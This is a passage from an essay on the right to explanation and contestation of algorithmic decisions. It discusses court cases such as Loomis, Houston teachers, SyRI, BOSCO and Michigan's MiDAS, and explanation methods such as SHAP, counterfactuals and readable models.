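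Robodebt suits the argument unusually well because its rule can be stated in one sentence. For models with no such rule, Vredenburgh argues that when the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or withholds entitlements, it may not use a procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to comply. Where people compete for a benefit, such as a job, a rough description of the procedure may be enough if it leaves all of them equally well placed. On this view, an agency should not stop benefits on the basis of an inscrutable score, however accurate, but an employer might be allowed to use one to draw up a shortlist.

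### The argument from trust

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on consent. They argue that consent to algorithmic processing is incomplete without some assurance of trust. A surgeon can describe an operation fairly fully in advance, but a company whose model keeps learning cannot tell customers everything it will infer from their data or do with it. Customers who agree are therefore relying on the company to behave well in circumstances that neither side can foresee. In their view, a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is uniquely suited to giving that assurance, so a right to later explanation helps to complete the consent.

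Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. One is the right of people whom a system has harmed or wronged to demand a remedial explanation. In 2019 a man received a credit limit on his Apple Card twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Without knowing what happened, the couple could not tell who should put it right. Kim and Routledge add that a real apology includes an explanation. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination in the card's lending, so the episode also shows why a company might want to be able to explain a decision that looks bad.

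The other right is to an updating explanation, which anyone whose data the company uses can request, even if they haven't been harmed. Trust should change with the evidence, and customers can't decide whether to keep trusting a company if they don't know what it has been doing. Managers report regularly to shareholders for the same reason.

This argument applies to some people whom Vredenburgh's does not cover, such as customers of a service they could easily leave. But it is weakest when the decision-maker has the most power over people. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary, and a benefits agency does not ask claimants for permission to look for fraud. It is also doubtful that only explanations can reassure customers. A company that submitted to independent inspection and promised compensation would give them considerable assurance,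 perhaps more than one that sent them explanations they could not verify.

### Cost, gaming and the double standard

Vredenburgh considers the dilemma that explanations simple enough for most people to use may leave out what matters, while detailed, personal ones would be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules at a general level and pay for free experts who help people apply them to their own cases, as welfare caseworkers used to do. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns of error that no single claimant could. This seems right, though it means that fulfilling the right to explanation costs more than adding a paragraph to a letter would.

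Some worry that people will game a scoring system if its decisions are explained to them. Vredenburgh replies that a causal explanation shows people what actually matters, so a borrower who follows it becomes more likely to repay. This reply works better for loans than for fraud detection, where the person gaming the system may want to keep cheating. Still, a fraud score that anyone can defeat by changing something irrelevant to fraud was probably not very good evidence anyway.

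An experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977 supports the objection that people often invent their reasons afterwards. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but explained their choice by its quality, and none mentioned its position. Schauer thinks many judicial opinions are not candid either, because judges write them to support a result rather than to report how they reached it. If we accept such reasons from people, it seems unfair to reject a plausible story about a score.

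Schauer's account of commitment suggests that giving a reason can constrain a person even when the reason is invented. A loan officer who says that an applicant's income is too low may be rationalising, but others can now check what she said, and she will find it awkward to lend to someone poorer the next day. A model goes on scoring people as before, whatever reason the bank puts in its letters. The reasons an institution gives for a score therefore need to be accurate from the start, or they will not describe its past decisions or constrain its future ones.

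John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics apply a double standard, demanding a transparency from algorithms that no human decision-maker could provide. Taylor makes the related point that a full right to explanation would expose institutions to more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers. Kim and Routledge answer that they want the same standard for everyone, and that data companies should owe customers what doctors already owe patients. Taylor notes that the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh openly defend a higher standard for algorithms.

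The charge of a double standard holds against anyone who wants every weight in a model explained, but not against those who ask only for a reason that bears on the case and that someone can test, because the law already expects this of officials. A formula may also deserve closer examination than a single official, since a mistake in it will recur in every case where it is used.

Taylor doubts that even the modest demand makes sense for software, which has no reasons of its own. The organisation that uses the software does have reasons but often keeps them secret, so Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. Outcomes can reveal that a system treats women worse than men, but they cannot establish whether a particular woman owes the money demanded of her. And when an organisation keeps its reasons secret, a court can order it to disclose them.

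### Loomis and the sentencing score

American courts have not always been willing to end the secrecy of scoring formulas. Police linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including trying to flee the police. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited a COMPAS report that put him at high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, kept the formula secret. Loomis argued that this denied him due process because he could not challenge the score's scientific validity. He also objected to COMPAS's use of gender.

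In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the criminal record and questionnaire answers that went into his score, and the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. The justices accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate. But they forbade judges to use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they required any pre-sentence report containing a score to include a written warning. The warning covers the secrecy of the formula, the reliance on group data, concerns about bias against minorities, and the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin.

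This is a weak remedy, because correcting the inputs does not help a defendant who thinks that the formula gives them the wrong weight. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges properly sceptical, since they do not indicate how far to discount a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself did not understand how COMPAS worked. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left both the warnings and the secrecy in place.

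### Houston's teachers and Idaho's disability budgets

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has contributed to pupils' test results. Courthouse News reported that the district aimed to dismiss 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated the algorithm as a trade secret, and Education Week (2017) noted that neither the teachers nor the district could verify the scores. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014.

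In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial but dismissed their other constitutional claims. A typing error or a fault in the code could make a teacher's score wrong, and the teacher had no way to find out. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because that would mean rerunning the analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge saw no need to force SAS, the company that calculated the scores, to reveal its secrets, because a public employer that cannot dismiss people fairly on the basis of a secret algorithm has to stop doing so.

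The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify, and the American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice because no contractor could or would meet the court's standard. Oddly, the teachers got more protection for their jobs than Loomis got against a six-year prison sentence. The best explanation is that in Houston the score could itself be the ground for dismissal, while Loomis's judge had given other reasons. That distinction encourages judges to cite a score and then add that they would have decided the same way without it.

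*K.W. v. Armstrong* went further, because the judge examined the formula. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for help that lets adults with developmental disabilities live in the community. In 2011 the state cut many of their budgets and sent notices that did not explain why. When participants asked, officials said the figures came from a formula that was a trade secret. The participants sued, and a federal judge, Lynn Winmill, blocked the cuts.

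The lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula, which used ordinary statistics. The records its developers started with were so poor that they discarded about two-thirds of them. In 2016 Winmill ruled that the budgets it produced were arbitrary and that participants had no adequate way to contest them. A 2017 settlement covering about 4,000 people required the state to develop a new method. Better notices alone would not have satisfied the ruling, because the state could have printed the calculation behind every cut and still had no good reason for any of them.

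### SyRI and BOSCO

European judges have relied less on an individual's right to a hearing and more on whether the public can check a system. SyRI, a Dutch programme used in poor neighbourhoods, linked government records, such as those on work, debts, housing and benefits, to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour, and it did not have to tell residents when the system flagged them.

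Civil rights groups challenged the SyRI legislation, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck it down for violating the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But neither they nor the people SyRI assessed could verify how it worked or whether it discriminated, so the judges held that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. SyRI was opaque because the government kept it secret, so much so that the court could not determine whether it used a complex model. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between authorities, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

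Spain's BOSCO is a much simpler program. Electricity companies use it to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills, and public regulations set out the conditions. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, concluded from test cases that the program was rejecting some people who qualified, including some on widow's pensions. Civio asked for the source code to compare the program with the law. The government refused on grounds of intellectual property and security, and two courts upheld the refusal.

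In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court reversed them and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It reasoned that when the state uses software to decide who receives a benefit, citizens must be able to check that the software applies the law correctly. It found that the state's copyright did not outweigh that interest, and noted that outside scrutiny can make a program more secure by exposing its faults. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided the same year, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that trade secrets do not automatically defeat a request for an explanation of a credit score.

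Source code is more useful for checking BOSCO than for checking many other scoring systems, because BOSCO follows written rules. A programmer can find the line that refuses a widow and compare it with the regulation. In a machine-learned system like Rotterdam's, the code mostly describes how to build the decision trees, so a reviewer would also need the trained model and the data. Even with BOSCO, a widow who has lost her discount is unlikely to read the program herself and depends on an organisation like Civio to do it for her. Civio spent years in court before it won the right to read the code.

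## What explanations of a score can and cannot show

Most people refused a benefit or a loan, like the widow who lost her electricity discount, have no use for source code. They want to know in a sentence or two what counted against them. A developer can make this possible by building a model simple enough to read. If the model is too complex to read, software can divide a score among the inputs that produced it, or find a change in the person's data that would have led to a different outcome.

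Suppose an agency gives benefit claimants 30 points for reporting a change of circumstances late, 25 for a recent change of address and 20 for self-employment. It investigates anyone who scores at least 60. One claimant meets all three criteria and scores 75, so the agency investigates her.

No two items in this model add up to 60, so the agency investigates only people who have all three. The designers may have missed this, but the model is simple enough for a reader to notice it.

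If the claimant had reported on time, she would have scored 45. If she had not moved, she would have scored 50, and if she had not been self-employed, 55. Any one of these differences would have spared her the investigation, so the agency could truthfully give the late report, the move or the self-employment as the reason for it. None of these explanations shows whether a change of address should count. To justify counting it, the agency would need evidence that people who have moved are overpaid more often, and an argument that it is fair to hold the move against them.

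### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a share of the score. One of the most widely used methods is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the contributors.

The calculation starts from the average score of all claimants, which is the best guess about someone of whom nothing is known. It then reveals the claimant's data one item at a time and records how much each item moves the expected score. The effect of an item can depend on what came before it, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. For input *i* out of *n* inputs:

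share of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a set of inputs already revealed, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score given those inputs. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The sum runs over every set that does not contain *i*. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so for models with many inputs the software usually has to estimate the result.

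When points add up, the order makes no difference. Each share is then the item's points multiplied by the difference between the claimant's value (1 if she has the item, 0 if not) and the average value. Suppose 20% of claimants report late, 20% have moved recently and 10% are self-employed. The average score is then 13.

| | Points | Share of claimants with the item | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
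| Late report | 30 | 20% | 30 × 0.8 = 24 |
| Change of address | 25 | 20% | 25 × 0.8 = 20 |
| Self-employment | 20 | 10% | 20 × 0.9 = 18 |

The three values add up to 62, which is the difference between her score and the average. Lundberg and Lee proved that within a broad class of methods, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up exactly, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes to give that input more effect.

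Each item's share of the credit still depends on whom the analyst compares the claimant with and on whether the analyst explains the score or the decision. If the comparison is with other self-employed claimants, self-employment gets a share of zero, because everyone in the comparison has it. The late report contributes most to the score. But if the analyst compares the claimant with someone who has none of the three items, each item gets exactly a third of the credit for the decision to investigate, because the agency investigates only when all three are present.

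Attribution helps with complexity because it can reduce the 500 decision trees in Rotterdam's model to a ranked list of inputs. It does little for people who lack technical literacy. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires, experts who assessed explanations found SHAP charts confusing, and two thought the charts might mislead people. Attribution also does not end secrecy, because the operator decides who sees the list.

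### How far attributions can be trusted

The shares can misrepresent a model even when the software calculates them correctly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes/no inputs. If the first is "yes", the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". For a person with "yes" for both, the output can change only if the first input changes. Yet SHAP gives the first input a share of zero and the second a share of 0.25. The first input's share is zero because SHAP averages two effects that cancel out: revealing that input before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1.

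That example is contrived, and it does not show how often real scores behave this way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic one, a model that predicts heart disease. The model's predicted risk for one patient fell when the patient's age was increased, even though the SHAP value for age rose with age among similar patients. A doctor looking at those SHAP values would naturally conclude that the model would rate this patient a higher risk if older. But changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of the other inputs, which a chart for age alone does not show.

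This cannot happen in a model that only adds up separate contributions from each input, such as the points score or Amsterdam's Smart Check. For those models, SHAP values show exactly how each input affects the score, though these models are also the easiest to understand without SHAP.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this point. It defines an explanation as informative if, compared with the score alone, it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs. SHAP values do this if the recipient knows that the model is a shallow decision tree, but not if she knows only that it is a decision tree of some size. A claimant who doesn't know how complex the model is therefore cannot safely infer from a SHAP chart what would happen if her circumstances changed. An agency could help by publishing limits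 on the model's complexity.

Different explanation methods also give different results. LIME, a popular alternative to SHAP, feeds the model many slightly altered versions of a person's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared the two on credit risk. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but whether the borrower owned a home ranked first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026), which used weather and credit data, found that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes differed even on whether an input pushed the result up or down.

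*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that they often measure different things, for instance by starting from different baselines, so agreement would be strange. This is a good answer for a specialist, who can check the settings, but it does not help a borrower whose letter lists only the "main factors".

Settling on a single explanation method would not help either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that tree-based and linear models with identical predictions have systematically different attributions. Two banks could therefore refuse the same applicants but give them different reasons, even if both banks used the same explanation software.

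### The smallest change that would alter the outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people a statement of what would have had to be different. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have agreed at £45,000. Ideally the change should be as small as possible. To find it, a computer looks for altered data *x*′ that minimise:

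λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the score for the altered data, and *y*′ is the score the person would have needed. The first term penalises missing that target, and the second penalises moving away from the real data. The computer increases λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the altered score is close enough. To measure the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs.

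The method was tested on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an admission test. One black student had a test score of 28 and a below-average prediction. According to the method, the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. For the same student and network, using a cruder measure of distance left the test score almost unchanged and raised the earlier grade average from 3.3 to an impossible 5.3.

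The result showed that the network used race, which is a strength of the method. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, in the points example, a letter about self-employment would not reveal that the agency also counted the change of address.

Their distance formula does not work for the points example. It divides each input's change by that input's typical variation, measured as the median distance from the median. This is zero for any yes/no input unless the population is evenly split, so the formula would divide by zero. The agency would need another measure. If it counted the items changed, the three explanations would tie. If it preferred the change that left the score closest to 60, it would mention self-employment.

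Anyone can understand a counterfactual, even without technical knowledge. The method avoids the system's complexity without reducing it, and it keeps the system's workings mostly secret. Wachter and colleagues count this secrecy as an advantage because organisations can explain decisions without disclosing how their systems work.

People may, however, read more into a counterfactual than it supports. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant that she would need $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that more than $14,000 would also be enough and that turning 34 by then will not matter. With a complex model, either assumption could be false. Günther and colleagues want lenders to send an "explanation card" stating the limits within which the advice holds. Their sample card, based on German credit data, advises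 an applicant to open a savings account but warns that this may not work if they also open a current account.

Sound advice about how to get approved can also become outdated. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that if many rejected applicants follow the advice and the lender then updates its model, the lender may reject them again.

### What people make of explanations

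User studies give limited support to the idea that counterfactuals are easy to use. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessed loans with the help of AI, and counterfactual explanations generally reduced their understanding of the information on the screen. People who have been refused a loan might respond differently, since they know their own circumstances. But they also differ from one another in which changes they find hard, so *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which gave 41 people realistic credit scenarios, argues that a mathematical measure of closeness should be adapted to the individual.

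More information can make people worse at judging a model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a model that predicted that every black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everybody would pass. Eighty-three lay participants each judged eight candidates after seeing the model's predictions. Some also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's data and profiles of similar candidates, all of them correct but useless for discovering what the model did. These participants agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. No participant fully worked out what the model based its predictions on.

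The experiment shows how easily an operator can win people's trust by choosing which accurate information to give them. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model. The experiment is therefore not an argument against attribution, which can help an auditor look for discrimination.

### Choosing which truth to tell

An operator can also choose among explanations that are all relevant. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that this choice can narrow what people are able to contest. They define contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

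1. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision.
2. Those that help someone do better next time concern things people can change, such as work experience. Those that help someone contest the decision usually concern things people cannot easily change and the operator should not have used, such as race.
3. One counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes, and the usual methods select for the first.
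4. An operator has little interest in supplying the second kind, and a person who never receives it may not know that there is anything to contest.

Suppose an employer tells a rejected applicant that he would have got the job with one more year of experience. It may also be true that he would have got it if he were white, even if the software treats that as a larger change. Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on the second fact even if it is not the "smallest" change and race was not the main reason for the rejection. The choice of explanation also matters in the points example. A claimant who moved to escape a violent partner would have a good objection to the 25 points for her change of address, but she would have no reason to raise it if the letter mentioned only self-employment.

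Checking each suspect input separately can miss the effect of changing several together. A rejected applicant might still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. With ten suspect yes/no inputs, there are 1,023 combinations to check. Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find mistakes in the data. If a bank has recorded someone's debts wrongly, it would do better to show her the record than to rely on a counterfactual that may not include the faulty entry.

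Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker. The number is limited because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. In the points example, three questions would be enough. But with Rotterdam's 315 inputs, a claimant would hardly know what to ask, so the case worker's help seems to be the more important part of the proposal.

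An explanation that makes a model look unreliable may not be enough to overturn its decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) imagine an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This suggests that the model is wrong about somebody with similar data, but it may still be right about her. They think she would have stronger grounds for a challenge if she could show that her data were wrong, that the model did not use decisive evidence, or that equally good models give different results for her.

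### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of this kind. She argues that an explanation of a complex model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, the organisation could use it and discard the original. An imitation that matches the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

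A model that imitates a scoring system can also match its results while calculating them differently. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The score could still be unfair in that case, but a defendant would need to challenge different inputs.

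Rudin instead proposes having the computer search for a readable model from the start, by minimising the error rate plus a penalty for each extra rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a new rule must correct at least 1% of cases to be worth including. For data from Broward County, Florida, this produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. Its faults are easy to see, such as predicting an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no previous offences.

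This comparison supports Rudin's claim that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability, at least for data made up of meaningful facts about people. The two-input formula that nearly matched COMPAS also supports it, as does the four-variable formula that did almost as well as the best entries in the American competition to predict families' lives. But the claim does not hold everywhere. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann et al., 2015) compared 41 methods and found that several complex ones predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression, the lending industry's standard readable method.

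Small losses of accuracy matter when a system scores many people. If the agency that flags 5,000 of its 100,000 claimants switched to a readable model and its precision fell from 20% to 18%, it would investigate 100 more people needlessly. But readable models make errors in the data easier to find. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results and correcting the data led to significant improvements.

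A readable model removes the opacity that comes from complexity and reduces the need for technical literacy, but its owner can still keep it secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. Publishing a points list would stop the operator from choosing a convenient explanation, because claimants could work out for themselves how any change in their details would alter their score. The list would not show why a given change, such as moving house, earns 25 points.

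Rudin proposes banning complex or secret models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce such a model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, since it does not assume readable models are always as good. It would force organisations to try them and let the public see how much accuracy the complex model adds.

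## The ability to contest a decision

Contestability is the practical ability to have a decision re-examined and reversed. With a published points list, a claimant could check the agency's arithmetic, find it correct and still think the decision is a mistake. An explanation may help her build a case, but it does not oblige anyone to hear it. In 2020, exam students in England could read Ofqual's formula, but only their school could appeal for them.

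Contesting a decision also differs from recourse, which is the ability to get a better outcome next time by changing one's circumstances. A bank that tells a rejected applicant to save another $10,000 is offering recourse, and assumes it was right to refuse her. If she replies that the bank has mixed up her records with someone else's, she is contesting the refusal. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, successful recourse changes both the decision and the fact behind it, because the applicant becomes someone who will repay. Successful contestation changes only the decision, so that it matches what was already true. Recourse therefore can't help someone accused of past fraud, because she can't change whether she committed it.

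### Decisions that are wrong on the facts or on the data

Freiesleben and colleagues define precisely what a person can contest. Let *y* be 1 if a claimant was overpaid and 0 if she was not. The normatively correct decision is the one that matches *y*. The agency cannot observe *y*, so it commits itself to acting whenever the probability of overpayment, given the claimant's data *x*, exceeds a threshold τ. The epistemically correct decision is then:

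*d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The agency does not know the true probability *p* either. Its actual decision uses a model's estimate of *p* and the data it has on file, which may contain mistakes. A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from *y*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from *d*(*x*).

Suppose an agency acts when the estimated chance of overpayment is above 15%, and 20% of people with a certain claimant's data were overpaid. She was not, like four in five people with the same data. The agency's data and estimate are both correct, so its decision to act is justified by what it knows, but it is still wrong about her. An appeal that puts the same data through the same model will fail again, so she can win only by producing evidence the model did not use, such as a payslip.

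These definitions hold decision-makers to their own aims and threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes end in negotiation, where an organisation's own principles are the easiest to use against it. But a claimant may also object to the rule itself, as the people who defeated Robodebt did. The claimant may argue that 15% is far too low a threshold for stopping a benefit, or that the law does not allow the agency to use one.

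### Pettit on contestation

The ability to contest decisions is central to the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). For Pettit, people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Governments have to interfere with people, and almost nothing they do has everyone's consent. Pettit argues that public power is tolerable if the people under it can effectively challenge decisions that disregard their interests and ideas. This requires decisions based on reasons that people can dispute, channels for disputing them, and a forum where challenges get a proper hearing.

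The argument applies even to very accurate systems. A claimant whom the score has never flagged has no error to complain about. But if the agency could stop her benefit without having to answer her objections, she depends on its continued good behaviour much as a slave depends on a master's.

People who challenge a decision often lose. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests that they should be able to regard the result as tough luck rather than the product of hostility toward people like them. This test is reasonable for a single appeal but harder to apply when the same group keeps losing. An appeal procedure that gives people no effective way to challenge an agency's decisions may even help the agency, which can point to it as proof that its power is under control.

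### What an effective challenge needs

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They classify existing procedures by whether the law sets detailed rules or a general standard, and by whether it only regulates the procedure or also gives people substantive rights. The right to contest in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is a general standard. Under the much more detailed American Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge, and the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. A general standard can be applied to systems that don't exist yet, but it leaves the organisation that made the decision to design the procedure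 for challenging it.

To contest a decision based on a score, a person must first receive a notice that states what the agency has concluded. She also needs the data and the rule the agency used, and enough time to find documents that may be years old. Someone other than the original decision-maker must hear the case, with the power to depart from the score and to consider evidence that was never entered into the model.

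The penalty should normally wait until the appeal is decided. Otherwise the agency gains from delay, and the claimant loses the income she would have used to fight her case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments stopped. Some people will appeal without grounds to keep the money longer, but an agency can recover money later more easily than a family can make up for months without it.

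The agency should also have to prove its accusation. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove their debts instead. If the claimant wins, the agency must return her money. It must also correct the entry that led to the decision, or the system may flag her again.

Contesting a decision requires a usable record of it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes that a record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things: explain the decision, tell what it may be relied on for, work it out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. To make it possible to work out a score again, the agency has to keep the model version and data it used, because it may later retrain the model or update the data. The agency should make the record when it decides, since a reader cannot distinguish a later account from a rationalisation.

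An agency can fill in a form without recording anything useful. Brandes found that a standard format check accepted an invented record that left blank both the rule applied and the way to challenge the decision. No check of the record alone can detect a false one. Of 25 real statements of reasons from online platforms that had restricted content or accounts, 18 had no text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small and does not cover benefits decisions, but a benefits claimant who received such a statement would have little to base a challenge on.

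### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency met almost none of these requirements. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which both looked for fraud and issued the findings. Government Technology reports that MiDAS operated without human backup until August 2015 and decided cases from as far back as 2007.

Many of the findings came from the same mistake that was behind Robodebt two years later. The agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she had reported no earnings. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that lawsuits also alleged the software accepted employers' reports that workers had quit, which made them ineligible for benefits, when they had been laid off. The agency fined people 400% of the benefits in question. With repayment and interest,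 it billed them for about five times what they had originally received.

People had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. But Michigan's Auditor General found that many had never received a notice (Michigan Public, 2016). The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how this could happen, based on the facts the claimants alleged. The agency's questionnaires did not explain why it was suspicious, and it sent them only to people's online accounts, with no letter or email. Teddy Broe, who had stopped using his account when his benefits ended, missed the deadline. The agency assessed more than $8,000 against him, took his tax refunds, and at first rejected his appeal as late.

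In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested on time through its website. The state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015 although nobody had decided his protest. He sued on 9 September, also on time. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and eventually returned his money.

Claimants who got a hearing usually won. The Auditor General found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. One claimant hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and the judge found no evidence of fraud (Michigan Public, 2015). According to the University of Michigan's explainer on MiDAS (2024), lawyers who took such cases found that the state could not produce evidence for its accusations.

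The agency's full review of MiDAS cases, finished in August 2017, covered 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and had $20.8 million to refund, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* gives a reversal rate of 85% for the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone. The totals imply a rate of roughly 44% for cases in which staff had been involved. The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from the first batch of cases reviewed, in which the agency found no fraud in 20,965 out of 22,427, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

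Some findings were reversed for lack of evidence, not because the agency had proved somebody innocent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging of wages. Reviewers therefore reversed findings based on averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many were reluctant to do. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but the agency should not have collected fines for fraud it could not prove, so 70% is a fair measure of the share of penalties that lacked support.

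Bauserman sued on behalf of everyone in his position, and the lawsuit took much longer than the review. In 2017 an appeal court dismissed it as filed too late. Two years later the Michigan Supreme Court revived it, ruling that the time limit ran from the seizure of the money, not the notice. In July 2022 the court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages when the state violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. Justice Cavanagh wrote for the majority that a right without a remedy is no right at all. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have applied a test from an earlier case and refused damages on these facts. The state later settled for $20 million. By then Bauserman had received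 his refund years earlier, and the case was about whether the state owed him anything more for taking his money without a hearing.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

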